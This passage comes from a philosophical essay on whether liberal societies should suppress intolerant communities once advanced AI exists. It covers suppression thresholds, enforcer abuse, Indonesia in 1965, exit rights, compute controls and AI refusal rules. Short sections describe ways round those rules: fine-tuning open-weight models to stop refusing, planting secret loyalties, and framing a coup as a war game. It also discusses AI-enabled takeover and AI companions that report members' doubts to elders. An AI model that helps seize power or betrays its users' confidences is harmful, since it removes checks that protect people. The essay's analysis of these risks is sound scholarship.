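One response would be to return to the 1956 standard, which did not require capacity. Suppose there were 100 small groups with the community's aims and combative attitude, and one of them would eventually obtain such an AI, but nobody could tell which. Under the 1956 standard, a court could ban all 100, including the 99 that would never obtain one. Under the 2017 standard, it would leave those 99 alone but might not act against the last group until after it had won. Even banning all 100 might not stop that group, because a few people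 who control a powerful AI do not need a legal party.

It would be better to keep the requirement and look for capacity earlier. Under the German test, courts already consider whether a party is making "qualified preparation" to carry out its aims. If members tried to steal a leading AI system or build drones in secret, a court could treat this as evidence of both preparation and possible success, and the police could arrest them without waiting for the court to rule. This approach would not require anyone to guess what a peaceful congregation might do in twenty years.

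Many preparations would look innocent, however. The community could use the same servers to tutor its children with an open-weight model or to help design weapons. A judge who saw only the invoice could not tell which use the community intended. Its doctrine would make the worse explanation more believable, so its members might come under suspicion for buying equipment that a university or a hospital also buys.

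## Why extreme stakes make the exception hard to limit

A frightened government might be willing to cast suspicion on some innocent believers. It could argue that an unnecessary raid does limited harm, while value lock-in would permanently take away everyone's freedom, so it should act against the community of 50,000 even if the community has only a tiny chance of ever taking over. Each step looks sensible, but together they would let a government suppress almost anyone.

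### How the threshold disappears

The following calculation is only an illustration, since nobody can measure most of the quantities in it. Let *p* be the chance that a group will end diversity if society tolerates it, and *L* the loss if it does. Let *s* be the chance that suppressing the group would prevent this, and *C* the cost of suppression, including the harm to the group's members. Suppression prevents an expected loss of *p* × *s* × *L*, so it pays if that is more than *C*, which means that

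*p* > *C*/(*s* × *L*)

We can set *C* at 1, so that *L* is how many times worse it would be to lose diversity than to suppress one community, and assume that suppression works half the time. If *L* is 10, the government should suppress only groups with more than a 20 per cent chance of ending diversity. If *L* is 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.2 per cent. If *L* is a million, it falls to 1 in 500,000.

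The risk from almost any group with illiberal opinions might exceed that last figure, and no group could show that it didn't. Even if the community's leaders opened their accounts and let inspectors into every barn, a careful official would not put the chance at zero, and nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 500,000 from one of 1 in 5,000. Rawls objected that the similar formula in *Dennis* could justify censorship to prevent even a distant evil. His objection is stronger when the evil is permanent, because it is hard to say how large *L* could be.

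Someone who thinks respect for persons forbids such trade-offs can reject the calculation altogether. But most people think some catastrophe, if likely enough, could justify restricting a group, and they have to say how likely it must be. Asking what the calculation leaves out is more useful than rejecting it.

### The danger from the enforcers

To suppress groups before they act, a government needs informers, files, surveillance, and police who will make arrests on suspicion. Somebody could use the same apparatus to end diversity. Let *r* be the chance of this, counting only the danger that suppression adds to whatever danger the state already posed. The expected cost of suppression is then *C* + *r* × *L*, so it pays only if, roughly,

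*p* > (*C*/*L* + *r*)/*s*

| *L* | Threshold without *r* | Threshold with *r* at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 2.0% |

The threshold no longer approaches zero as the stakes rise, because a larger *L* also makes a takeover by the enforcers worse. It never falls below *r*/*s*, which is 2 per cent here. The government could still act against a group that had stolen a leading AI system and had a 20 per cent chance of using it to take over.

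This floor depends on how well suppression works. If it works only a quarter of the time, the floor doubles to 4 per cent, and if *r* is as large as *s*, suppression is never worthwhile. The formula also assumes that a takeover by the enforcers would be as bad as one by the group. If it were half as bad, as it might be if officials from a liberal state left people more freedom than a sect would, the floor would be 1 per cent. But officials who seize power are unlikely to be typical of those who served before them.

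The floor is also only as reliable as the estimate of *r*, and an official who puts *r* at 0.01 per cent gets a floor of 0.02 per cent. An official could easily make such a low estimate when a government extends suppression to a second group, because the surveillance system already exists and one more target seems to add almost no danger. The third and fourth targets seem to add even less. This reasoning would be sound if *r* stopped growing, but a wider apparatus reaches more people and leaves fewer independent groups to resist its misuse.

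States of emergency provide some evidence about *r*, since they give governments extra powers to meet an exceptional threat. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If a democracy's ordinary chance of eroding were 4 per cent, that increase would raise it to 7 per cent. Emergencies may not have caused all of this difference, because a leader who already plans to weaken the courts has a reason to declare one. The figure suggests that *r* is too large to ignore, but it is not an estimate of *r*, because erosion is much less serious than the end of diversity.

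The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a study of five formerly stable democracies describes how emergency powers can do this damage. After a failed coup in 2016, Turkey's government used two years of emergency rule to purge judges, civil servants and academics and replace the parliamentary system with a presidential one. From 2015, Hungary's government ruled under successive emergencies over migration, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and often gained powers unrelated to the crisis. The institute chose countries where democracy had declined, so its study can't show how often this happens. It also notes that many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

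South Korea, another of the five, had a narrow escape in December 2024. President Yoon Suk-Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to take over parliament, but protesters and parliamentary staff stopped him within a night, helped by some hesitation in the security forces. Robot soldiers might not have hesitated, so advanced AI could increase *r* as well as *p*.

Enforcers will tend to underestimate *r*. They know their own intentions, but *r* also depends on colleagues with other plans and on whoever wins a later election and inherits the files. They read weekly reports about the suspected group but get none about themselves. Anyone who plans to abuse the power will insist that the risk is negligible. In *Liberal Tolerance for an Intolerant Age*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2024) argues more generally that people, especially the powerful, cannot be trusted to police the right people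 at the right time and with the right amount of force. An honest government can get any of these wrong without trying to end diversity.

### Fifty harmless communities for one dangerous one

Suppose all 50 million people in the country live in 1,000 communities of 50,000 each, and exactly one of those communities would end diversity if the others tolerated it. The government has a test that flags a dangerous community 95 per cent of the time and clears a harmless one 95 per cent of the time.

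The test will probably flag the dangerous community, but it will also flag 5 per cent of the 999 harmless ones. That is about 50 communities, with 2.5 million members. So about 50 of the 51 flagged communities are false positives, because dangerous communities are so rare. If 100 of the 1,000 were dangerous, about two thirds of the communities the same test flagged would be dangerous.

A flagged community therefore has only about a 1.9 per cent chance of being the dangerous one, just below the 2 per cent floor. If *L* were 1,000, a government that ignored *r* would have a threshold of 0.2 per cent and would suppress all 51 flagged communities. If *L* were above about 38,000, it would suppress every community, even those that had passed the test, because the test misses a dangerous community one time in 20.

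The minister might answer that the government should judge the programme as a whole. The 51 communities it would suppress include the dangerous one 95 per cent of the time, and suppression works half the time. If the dangerous community would otherwise be certain to succeed, the reply is strong, because the programme has a 47.5 per cent chance of saving diversity. But if that community has only a 1 in 20 chance of success, the programme reduces the chance of disaster by about 2.4 percentage points. If giving officials the power to suppress 2.5 million people adds more than that to the chance that someone misuses it to end diversity, the programme makes things worse, even before counting the harm to the 50 innocent communities.

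If a second test's errors were independent of the first's, only two or three harmless communities would fail both. But tests of sermons and of schoolbooks would tend to produce the same errors, because both measure doctrine. Evidence that a community was secretly buying weapons would be more independent. In practice, nobody could know that a test was 95 per cent accurate, because measuring its accuracy would require many past cases of small communities that had acquired the means to take over a country, and there are hardly any.

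### Marcuse's permanent emergency

Herbert Marcuse's essay on repressive tolerance turns an emergency exception into a general one. He had fled Nazi Germany and was writing in the United States in 1965, when a nuclear war could have begun at any time. Marcuse argued that free discussion leads towards truth only if people can think for themselves, and that Americans could not, because the media and the economy had shaped their opinions in advance. If a magazine printed one favourable and one unfavourable report on the FBI, he wrote, the favourable one would probably win, because readers already admired the FBI. He concluded that tolerating every view equally protects whoever is already in power.

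Besides this argument about fairness, Marcuse made one about danger. Courts traditionally allowed a government to restrict speech if it created a clear and present danger, as when someone shouts "fire" in a theatre. Marcuse thought this test no longer worked because a technical error or a leader's rash speech could now set off a total catastrophe, which put all of society in the position of the theatre audience. He said that in the Nazis' case the distance between propaganda and action "had become too short", and that mankind might have avoided Auschwitz and a world war if democracies had withdrawn tolerance when the future leaders began their campaign. His argument implies that a government should act while a movement is still only talking.

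Marcuse accepted that suspending freedom of speech and assembly is justified only when the whole of society is in extreme danger. But he claimed that society was already in such danger, and that the emergency had become "the normal state of affairs". If the emergency is permanent, the condition no longer limits when these freedoms can be suspended. His list of movements that should lose them includes those that promote aggressive policies, armament, chauvinism, and racial or religious discrimination, but also people who oppose the extension of public services, social security and medical care. This puts a voter who thinks pensions are too expensive in the same category as a Nazi, although nobody has shown that lower pensions lead to mass killing.

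Marcuse still opposed all censorship of art and defended indiscriminate tolerance in science, academic discussion and private religion. He also wrote that democratic tolerance is always more humane than a system that sacrifices the rights of living people for future generations. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. *Revisiting Marcuse on Repressive Tolerance* reads the essay as provocation and irony in defence of dissent, which could resolve the conflict. This reading fits his admission that no existing government would carry out the proposal. But in a 1968 postscript he restated the proposal to restrain the liberty of the Right, with no sign of irony.

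The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre replied in The New York Review of Books in 1969 that tolerance aims at rationality rather than truth. A rational person may hold many false beliefs, but can correct them by staying open to criticism. People who silence their critics lose that chance, even if they start out right. MacIntyre thought this had happened to Marxism in the Soviet Union once the state enforced it. Other things also went wrong there, but the point applies directly to *r*, because the critics a government silences may be the ones who would have warned it that its powers were becoming dangerous.

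The historian Pertti Ahonen, who reconsidered Marcuse's essay after sixty years, calls its limits on toleration "dangerously broad in scope" and objects most to its defence of violence. But he would also tolerate only causes that people can defend peacefully, with rational, evidence-based arguments and respect for those who disagree. He would refuse toleration especially to causes that advocate exclusion, hatred or violence. Read literally, his standard still rules out too much, because a monk whose faith rests on revelation alone would fail it.

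Advanced AI could let a leader move from speech to violence much faster than in 1965, because a leader with an AI army could carry out a massacre without persuading anyone. This weakens the case for silencing preachers. The Nazis' speeches were dangerous largely because they recruited people to carry out the crimes. If a leader needs no recruits, banning his sermons would still leave him with the weapons, and others would lose a warning of what he might do.

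### Who decides

Yascha Mounk's main objection to censorship is that the people who decide whom to silence are "virtually by definition, the powerful". They are also good at convincing themselves that they are defending freedom. The label of intolerance is easy to apply to new targets. The villains in the popular cartoon about Popper's paradox are Nazis, but a later version uses the same argument against Muslims who preach intolerant forms of Islam.

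Mounk would draw the line at violence. He thinks the law must stop people who beat up members of a minority or plan a coup, while people who merely hold or express hateful views should face criticism and social exclusion. He adds that in many democracies with fairly open debate, prejudice has declined without censorship. For example, fifty years ago most Americans thought interracial marriage was deeply immoral, and now most have no objection to it.

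The best answer to Mounk is that somebody powerful has to decide in any case. Police officers and judges decide who counts as violent, and they can be biased too. Weimar's courts, for example, were often lenient towards right-wing violence. If the state declines to decide, the strongest private group may decide instead. Marcuse made a related point when he asked who could tell liberating movements from repressive ones. He remarked that even in the most democratic countries, small groups not subject to effective popular control have made the final decisions, so leaving those decisions to intellectuals might be no worse.

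This answer shows that distrust of the powerful cannot rule out every exception, since it would also rule out criminal law. But powerful people can bend predictions about a doctrine much more easily than judgements about a past act. A judge deciding whether a man burned down a temple can examine the ashes and hear witnesses, and other people can check the verdict. If the question is whether a doctrine will lead to tyranny in twenty years, the judge has little to examine except the doctrine. Marcuse's suggestion for choosing enforcers also has a problem, because every movement thinks its own intellectuals are the rational ones.

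Mounk's line still leaves a gap, because a group that steals a powerful AI system may not commit any violence until nobody can stop it. But the theft is a crime, and a court can verify it in much the same way as a burning. Mounk's reassuring evidence about prejudice doesn't cover this case, because it concerns people who had to win over the public.

### How repression spread in Indonesia

On 1 October 1965 a group of Indonesian army officers kidnapped and killed six generals. The surviving army leaders, under Major General Suharto, blamed the Communist Party (PKI), which had about 3.5 million members and was the largest communist party in any country not under communist rule. Communists had abolished political freedom where they ruled, so fear of the party had some basis. Cribb and Ford, in *The killings of 1965-66*, cite research that its leaders were closely involved in the attack on the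 generals but had much more limited aims than seizing power. Within about five months, soldiers and civilians killed roughly half a million people, nearly all of them associated with the Left. More than a million passed through detention camps.

*Down to the Very Roots* (Robinson, 2017) argues that the army directed this violence, which later governments described as a spontaneous popular reaction. The army armed and trained militias, supplied the trucks, and drew up lists. An English engineer in East Java told British diplomats that the local commander had sorted communists into five categories and had orders to kill everyone in the first three. Melvin (2017), in *Mechanics of Mass Murder*, found intelligence files in Aceh in which the military leadership called the campaign an "annihilation operation".

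The army soon counted people as enemies merely for staying out of its campaign. It told newspaper editors that anyone who printed criticism of the campaign would count as an ally of the PKI. In Bali it taught villagers that nobody could be neutral. In Aceh, according to a witness Robinson quotes, the regional commander told a crowd that he would punish them if they found party members in their village and did not kill them. Even former communists joined the attacks to prove their loyalty.

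The army also invented evidence. It spread a story that members of a women's organisation loosely linked to the party had castrated the generals and gouged out their eyes. Official autopsies disproved this, and Robinson concludes that Suharto and other senior officers knew it was false. Soldiers reported finding knives, sickles and ice-picks in communists' homes, but almost any household owned such tools. Frightened neighbours could not check these claims, and the army controlled the newspapers.

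The death toll depended heavily on the local commander. In West Java, General Ibrahim Adjie was as anticommunist as his colleagues but preferred mass arrests, and relatively few people were killed there. In Bali, the mass killings began only after Suharto's side had pushed aside a reluctant commander and governor, and about 80,000 people died in a little over three months.

The enforcers then kept the power they had gained. The army forced President Sukarno aside, and Suharto ruled until 1998. According to Cribb and Ford, his government used the alleged communist threat to justify its political controls, and relatives of former prisoners faced restrictions, including children born after 1965. *1965 Today* reports that millions of survivors and relatives lost their civil rights.

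Indonesia in 1965 shows that an exception can spread very quickly when the people who decide who counts as an enemy also control the evidence and the weapons. It does not show what a court-supervised exception would do, because Indonesia was not a liberal democracy and the army was a rival of the PKI. West Germany banned its communist party in 1956 and remained a democracy.

Sixty years later, communism is still illegal in Indonesia. The new criminal code sets a prison sentence of up to four years for publicly promoting it (Jakarta Globe, 2026). In January 2026, the law minister, Supratman Andi Agtas, defended the ban by saying that communism contradicts Pancasila, the state philosophy, and said that people may still study it academically (Yaputra, 2026). The same article of the code covers any other ideology that the authorities consider contrary to Pancasila, so a prosecutor does not have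 to show that the defendant is a communist.

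## Protections that apply to every community

A society could try to contain every community, through rules that limit what anyone may do to others and apply equally to monasteries, companies and ministries. Nobody would then have to rule on whose values are intolerant. For example, a court can convict someone of stealing an AI model by deciding only who took it, without having to decide whether a doctrine contradicts the state philosophy, as a conviction under Indonesia's new code requires.

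### Nozick's framework for utopia

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asks what the best world would be for people who want very different things. He doubts that one kind of life would be best for people as unlike as Moses and Elizabeth Taylor, so he proposes a framework in which people can start whatever communities they like, try to attract members, and leave if they are disappointed.

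A community inside this framework can be very strict. For example, Nozick would let it restrict which books circulate among its members, although he would not let a state do that to a whole country. The framework forbids imposing a way of life on people who have not joined. Nozick distinguishes three kinds of utopian. "Existential" utopians want their kind of community to exist for those who choose it. "Missionary" utopians want everyone to join but would only use persuasion. "Imperialistic" utopians would force everyone to join. Existential and missionary utopians can accept the framework, but imperialistic utopians will oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them.

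The community of 50,000 has an imperialistic doctrine but spreads it only by preaching. Under the framework, officials would leave it alone today and stop it if it marched on the next town. They would judge it by its actions, so they would not need to read its sermons.

Nozick proposes a central authority to keep communities from invading one another. He doesn't address how to control such a powerful authority, saying he has nothing to add to what others have written about federations and checks and balances. That was reasonable in 1974, but if one community could secretly build an army of robots, the authority would need either a stronger army or a way to monitor every workshop, and the other communities would have to trust it with that power. Nozick also admits that children are a difficulty. They should learn what other communities are like, but their parents may have founded their own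 community to prevent that.

William MacAskill similarly proposes using charter cities, which set their own laws, to try out almost any social structure in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* reports that he would combine them with fairly free migration, so people could leave societies they disliked. Quillette's *The Problem with Longtermism* (2022) calls such projects quixotic and almost certainly counterproductive. Building new cities may well be impractical, but the framework could work with existing towns, as long as people can move between them.

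### Kukathas and the right to leave

Chandran Kukathas goes further than Nozick in leaving groups alone. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures a free society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. No island has to be liberal internally. The state keeps the peace between them but does not try to make them just. The individual's protection is an exit right, meaning a member's effective freedom to leave.

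Kukathas bases this on conscience. In a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (Schliesser 2023), he says our basic interest is in "not being forced to embrace, or become implicated, in ends we find repugnant". He denies that we have a similar interest in living a life we have chosen. On his account, someone who has lost his faith but must keep praying is therefore badly off, while a woman who has never considered any life but her mother's is not, provided she can accept it.

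Critics reply that leaving can be nearly impossible even when the law allows it. Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that the members who most need to leave are often the least able to, such as a girl who has had little schooling and married at sixteen. Leaving can also mean losing financial security. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), Canada's Supreme Court held that members whom a Hutterite colony had expelled for joining another church could not claim a share of its property, and they left with almost nothing after years of work there. Kukathas accepts that his view leaves some people badly treated, but he fears a state with the power to correct every community more than he fears many small oppressive groups.

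Close surveillance intensifies this dispute. A doubter in the community of 50,000 can now sound out a cousin or borrow a visitor's phone. If every member had the AI companion described earlier, which reports doubts to the elders, the elders could intervene before she had admitted to herself that she wanted to leave. She would still have the legal right to leave, and nobody would physically stop her.

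A society could bar every AI adviser from passing on a person's private conversations without that person's free consent, whether the adviser belongs to a church, an employer or a husband. It could also give anyone who leaves a closed community some money and a place to stay. The community would still be free to teach its doctrine and to shun people who left.

Officials could check whether the right to leave was real by talking privately to a random sample of members. If 2 per cent of the community wanted to leave but did not dare, a sample of 200 would include about four of them on average, and the chance of it including none would be under 2 per cent. This is far less intrusive than watching 50,000 people, but it works only if the members who want to leave trust the interviewer. It also would not help a man who does not want to leave because his tutor has answered his questions since he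 was four. Kukathas would say he has no complaint. Okin would ask who chose the tutor, which seems the better response, since the man never had the chance to refuse the tutor.

Even a perfect exit right protects only members. A neighbour whom the community conquers has nowhere to go.

### Limits on computing power and theft

Neighbours would be safer if no group could obtain overwhelming AI. Some proposals in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* aim to keep such AI from fanatics. Althaus and colleagues compare computing power to uranium. Controls on uranium slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, which only nine states now have. Althaus and colleagues think computing power may be the easiest ingredient of AI to monitor. Governments could prevent chip smuggling and require chips that verify their own location. AI companies could also protect their models better. The essay cites a RAND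 analysis that found them unprepared for the most capable attackers, such as well-resourced states.

A government can apply these protections without judging any community's doctrine. It could, for example, license every computing cluster above a certain size and inspect them all on the same terms. An intolerant community could go on tutoring its children with an open-weight model on a small cluster, but like anybody else, it would need a licence before building one a thousand times larger.

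Althaus and colleagues would use some of the tools more selectively. They want to keep advanced chips away from fanatical regimes and important data centres out of autocracies, where a government could seize them. This is probably sensible between countries, because North Korea is not going to submit to fair inspection, but within a country it would bring back the question of who counts as a fanatic.

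Limits of this kind weaken over time. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a capability that now requires a thousand times what the community can afford would come within its reach in about ten years. Protection against theft loses its value sooner, when somebody publishes a comparable model. A licensing system that leaves only a few licence holders also concentrates the technology in the hands of company heads and officials, whom Forethought considers the most likely to stage a coup.

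One way to deal with the licence holders is to limit them as well. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, 30 November 2026) calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A limit on everybody would stop any one group from getting far ahead. But it would be hard to maintain, because each country would fear that another was secretly exceeding it, and the companies that help to draft it have an interest in where it is set.

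### AI systems that refuse to help

Coups used to fail when soldiers refused to take part, and developers can try to build AI that refuses too. This protection would work even after a group had access to powerful AI. Forethought recommended it in its report on coups, and Althaus and colleagues endorse it.

Anthropic has published such a rule in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Claude's refusal is meant to provide the check that AI might otherwise remove. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, quotes the central sentence, which compares Claude to a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters. The rule also covers requests from Anthropic itself. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the people who hold it gained it by a fair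 process such as an election, whether courts and voters can still check it, and whether those people acted openly. In the most extreme cases, the text forbids Claude to help, whatever the argument for helping.

OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises them around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and the minimisation of harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the "red-line principles" unchanged. In the earlier version, these principles prohibited using the models for persecution, for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. Two additions would make the rules harder to evade. A model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task. It should also treat the side effects of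 its actions as real, even if somebody describes the task as a simulation, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. That exception could leave a loophole, because someone who disguises a coup as a war game could also write those instructions.

Under either set of rules, whether the AI helps depends on the request, regardless of what the person asking believes. The community could get help with a sermon, a school timetable or an election leaflet. Neither the community nor the interior minister could get help with disabling the police radio network.

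The rules bind only models whose developers choose to apply them. The community could download an open-weight model and train it to stop refusing. A developer could also publish good principles while building a secret loyalty into a model, which is why Forethought wants outsiders to audit models for such loyalties. An essay in Lawfare points out that a constitution in the political sense limits the ruler to protect the ruled, and that Anthropic's document is not meant to do this. Anthropic wrote the document and can change it. Anthropic's current web page, *Claude's Constitution*, also says that some models built for specialised uses do not fully fit the document and that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to it.

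Deciding whether a use of power is legitimate also takes judgement. South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in some circumstances, but not shut down parliament, as the president tried to do in 2024. An AI system in the army would have had to work that out within minutes, perhaps while officers fed it false reports. Soldiers face the same problem, but they don't all respond in the same way, whereas a million copies of one model might all make the same mistake. Some researchers propose AI that simply follows the law. This would stop most coups, since coups are illegal, but it would not stop a party that won an election and then changed the law one step at a time.

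Althaus and colleagues also want to test AI models for fanatical traits, and suggest that the law could require models to meet certain standards before release. These tests need to be chosen carefully. A test of whether a model will help plan a massacre applies to every developer alike. But if models had to avoid expressing too much certainty about God, the law would ban the community's tutor and most religious teaching software, and an official would have to decide how much certainty to allow.

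### Guarantees and trades between value systems

None of these measures changes what the community wants. Its neighbours could also offer to guarantee its towns and schools permanently if it does the same for theirs.

Let winning everything be worth 1 to the community, losing everything 0, and the secure possession of its own towns *g*. Let *w* be its chance of winning if it fights. Ignoring the costs of fighting, it does better under the guarantee if

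*g* > *w*

Today an intolerant community's chance of winning, *w*, is practically zero, so almost any guarantee is attractive. If its members mainly want to live by their own rules, the guarantee's value relative to winning, *g*, might be 0.9, and they would keep the bargain even if they were likely to win. If they care only about the share of the country that lives by those rules, *g* is 0.001, because their own towns hold 50,000 of 50 million people. They would then fight for any chance of winning better than 1 in 1,000.

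The parties could improve *g* by trading. The philosopher Toby Ord defined moral trade in 2015 as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In his example, someone who cares about poverty agrees to stop eating meat if a vegetarian gives money to the poor, and each thinks the world has improved. Suppose the community regards killing animals as the worst of its neighbours' sins, and the neighbours care far more about safety than about meat. The neighbours could close the slaughterhouses in the surrounding district in exchange for the community letting inspectors see its servers.

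MacAskill hopes for a future built from bargains like this, which Reason describes as a compromise among worldviews in which everyone gets most of what they want. Althaus and colleagues doubt that fanatics would join. Hedonists and people who prize wisdom could agree to create beings who are both happy and wise, but no arrangement could satisfy both the Nazis and the Jews they wanted to eliminate. Fanatics may also regard any compromise as betrayal, and they may be more willing to make threats. The risk of threats is a reason to trade only for things a group can contribute, because if neighbours reward a group for calling off a threat, other groups will learn to make threats.

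These doubts apply most strongly to a group that is fanatical in all three senses Althaus and colleagues describe. The community of 50,000 takes in elderly outsiders and trades at the market, so it can evidently accept some compromise. The harder problem is that it may sign sincerely while *w* is close to zero, then reconsider once AI has raised *w* to one half. Its neighbours might also reconsider if they became strong enough to stop caring what it did.

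The terms are also difficult to draft. Althaus and colleagues note that a settlement giving every group broad sovereignty would leave fanatics unchecked within their own territory, while one that pooled decisions would give fanatics a vote on what happens in everyone else's territory. They compare this to the paradox of tolerance. They suggest a founding charter whose most important clause forbids deliberately inflicting extreme suffering on any sentient being against its will. This clause would leave the community's way of life almost untouched and would be compatible with most value systems. But a closed community could conceal such suffering, particularly that of digital minds on a private server, so enforcing the clause would again require someone with the power to inspect the community.

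### The lock-in paradox

If a guarantee must hold even after one side stops wanting it, it needs an enforcer that neither side can overpower, and AI could provide one. The methods that would let a tyrant preserve his goals for millions of years could instead preserve a promise of toleration. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), for Forethought, lists AI-enforced institutions among the ways early choices could become permanent.

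A permanent guarantee of toleration is itself a lock-in. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", meaning that we need to lock in some institutions and ideas "to prevent a more thorough-going lock-in of values" (the passage is reproduced with cuts in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*). He argues that leaving everything to competition would not keep the future open, because the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would suppress the rest. His suggestions include international norms to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one firm from dominating a market.

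The argument has the same form as Popper's, with permanence in place of tolerance. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote the post, objects that a power able to limit competition between nations, or to stop the world from changing while people reflect on their values, could itself take over and make its own values permanent. This is the risk *r* of misused enforcement on a larger scale. Hanson also guesses that values would converge faster under such a power than under competition. His suggestion that competition is safer is less convincing because it relies on his doubt that any group could use AI to get far ahead of the others. If one could, competition might end with a single winner.

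In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) question whether anyone needs the enforcer. They point out that the argument for AI lock-in assumes a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist to prevent one. Liberal societies have other ways to make promises credible. For example, when the rich extend the vote to the poor, they commit themselves to future taxes, because the vote is hard to take back. Goldstein and Salib grant that AI could make a bargain very strong and long-lasting, but they do not see why the bargainers would want that.

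One reason is that some groups expect to grow weaker. The community of 50,000 might want a permanent promise from its neighbours today if it thought they would soon have better AI, but they would have little reason to give one if they expected the same. So Goldstein and Salib are probably right that a permanent settlement by general agreement is unlikely unless nobody knows who is about to win.

Their emphasis on institutions matches an earlier criticism of MacAskill. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) argues that anyone who fears rigid values should study the practices that prevent empire and sustain diversity, and that MacAskill instead writes as if technology determines lock-in. This criticism of the book's emphasis is fair, although past institutions that prevented empire mostly relied on people who could refuse to serve one.

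### Schliesser's objection

Eric Schliesser, a philosopher who wrote a series of posts on MacAskill's book, thinks the proposed guarantee is less neutral than it looks. MacAskill writes that if some values will guide the future permanently, they should be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory", though he would prefer to remove the risk of lock-in altogether, partly so that nobody feels pressure to lock in their own values first. Schliesser answers that favouring a plurality of values is different from accepting people who disagree deeply and do not intend to explore anything. To accept them, a society must tolerate views that are closed-minded and wary of moral risk.

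A monk who has taken vows for life is not experimenting. If his neighbours protect him because they see his life as an experiment in living, they do so for a reason he rejects, and they may lose interest in protecting him once they think they have the results. Schliesser adds that MacAskill writes as though "we" could legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. Schliesser expects people who find the proposed ends repugnant to resist them, and to resent being overlooked by planners.

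The best reply is that institutions can stay open to change even if the people in them do not. A constitution can allow amendments without requiring any citizen to want one. Prospect reads MacAskill as defending "meta-values", principles that let a society keep improving without committing to one political or religious morality. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, takes the book's main lesson to be that we should leave choices open for later generations because they will probably know more than we do. The monk could accept both ideas without doubting his beliefs. He would only have to leave other people's choices alone, and he could live in one of MacAskill's charter cities.

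This reply works only if the guarantee is limited to what people do to one another. Its supporters would undermine the reply if they also used schools, subsidies or AI tutors to make everybody more exploratory, and MacAskill's hope for moral progress gives them a motive to do that. Even a narrow guarantee cannot satisfy everyone. A believer who thinks he has a duty to save his neighbours by force will find it repugnant to stand by, which is a serious loss by Kukathas's standard. His neighbours would lose the same thing, and more, if he were allowed to use force. That seems a sufficient answer to him, though it is not a neutral one.

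The point about consent is harder to answer because people who are not yet born cannot vote on a guarantee. The most anyone can do for them is leave them able to change the guarantee later.

### A guarantee that can be revised

Locke was among the most thoughtful defenders of toleration alive in 1689. If he had owned incorruptible machines then and told them to enforce his principles of toleration forever, they would still be refusing it to Catholics and atheists.

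A guarantee written now would probably contain mistakes too. Its drafters would have to decide, for instance, whether it protects AI systems, and Goldstein and Salib leave open whether these systems have any wellbeing that matters morally. They think one of the main arguments for democracy is that it can correct errors. Voters don't need to know the best policy, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and remove the people in charge. Goldstein and Salib think this matters more in the far future, when there will be more uncertainty and bad policies could last longer.

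Article 79 of Germany's Basic Law permanently forbids any amendment that affects human dignity or the basic principles of democracy, but the ban lasts only while judges and officials obey it. If AI enforced such a ban, it would no longer depend on human obedience, and nobody could change it, even unlawfully.

The weakness of a revisable guarantee is that someone may repeal it. If the chance of repeal is 0.1 per cent a year, the guarantee has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Countries have lost their freedoms and recovered them, so repeal need not be final unless whoever repeals the guarantee then locks in other values.

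Let *k* be the chance that this happens, and *L* the loss if it does. A permanent guarantee avoids this loss but has two costs of its own. It may contain a serious mistake that nobody can ever correct, with probability *m* and loss *M*. Someone may also misuse its enforcer to end diversity, with probability *r*. So the permanent guarantee is better only if, roughly,

*k* > *m* × *M*/*L* + *r*

If a serious mistake has a 50 per cent chance of happening and would be a fifth as bad as losing diversity, and *r* is 1 per cent, then *k* must be above 11 per cent. Nobody knows these numbers, but *m* is surely large for a first draft, and a society can reduce *k* without making anything permanent.

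It can do so by making the procedure for revision harder to change than the rules themselves. Limits on AI voting are one example of a rule that needs such protection. If every AI system had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could create the most voters. The community of 50,000 could then run about 50 million copies of a model with its doctrine, outvote the rest of the country, and repeal the guarantee by an ordinary majority. Goldstein and Salib suggest capping the total share of AI votes or excluding systems that only do one person's bidding, and they think many such rules belong in a constitution, where an ordinary majority can't change them. Amendments could also require two votes ten years apart, so that nobody who captured the government for a year could complete one.

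The same question arises on a small scale for the rules that AI developers write. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that it is much too early for Anthropic to make Claude's constitution difficult to amend, because it is at best a second draft and circumstances will change quickly. He is right about most of the document, but less clearly right about the rule against helping anyone seize power, because the people best placed to delete that rule are among those it is meant to stop. A company could let outsiders veto changes to that one rule and remain free to revise everything else.

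MacAskill's "long reflection" would postpone the choice. He suggests that humanity, once safe from catastrophe, might spend centuries working out what a good future is before doing anything irreversible. Goldstein and Salib suspect that this would be illiberal in practice. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years, so a society that wanted to reflect before such a change would have to prevent even ordinary growth. Althaus and colleagues add that people would have to decide whether fanatics may take part before the reflection begins.

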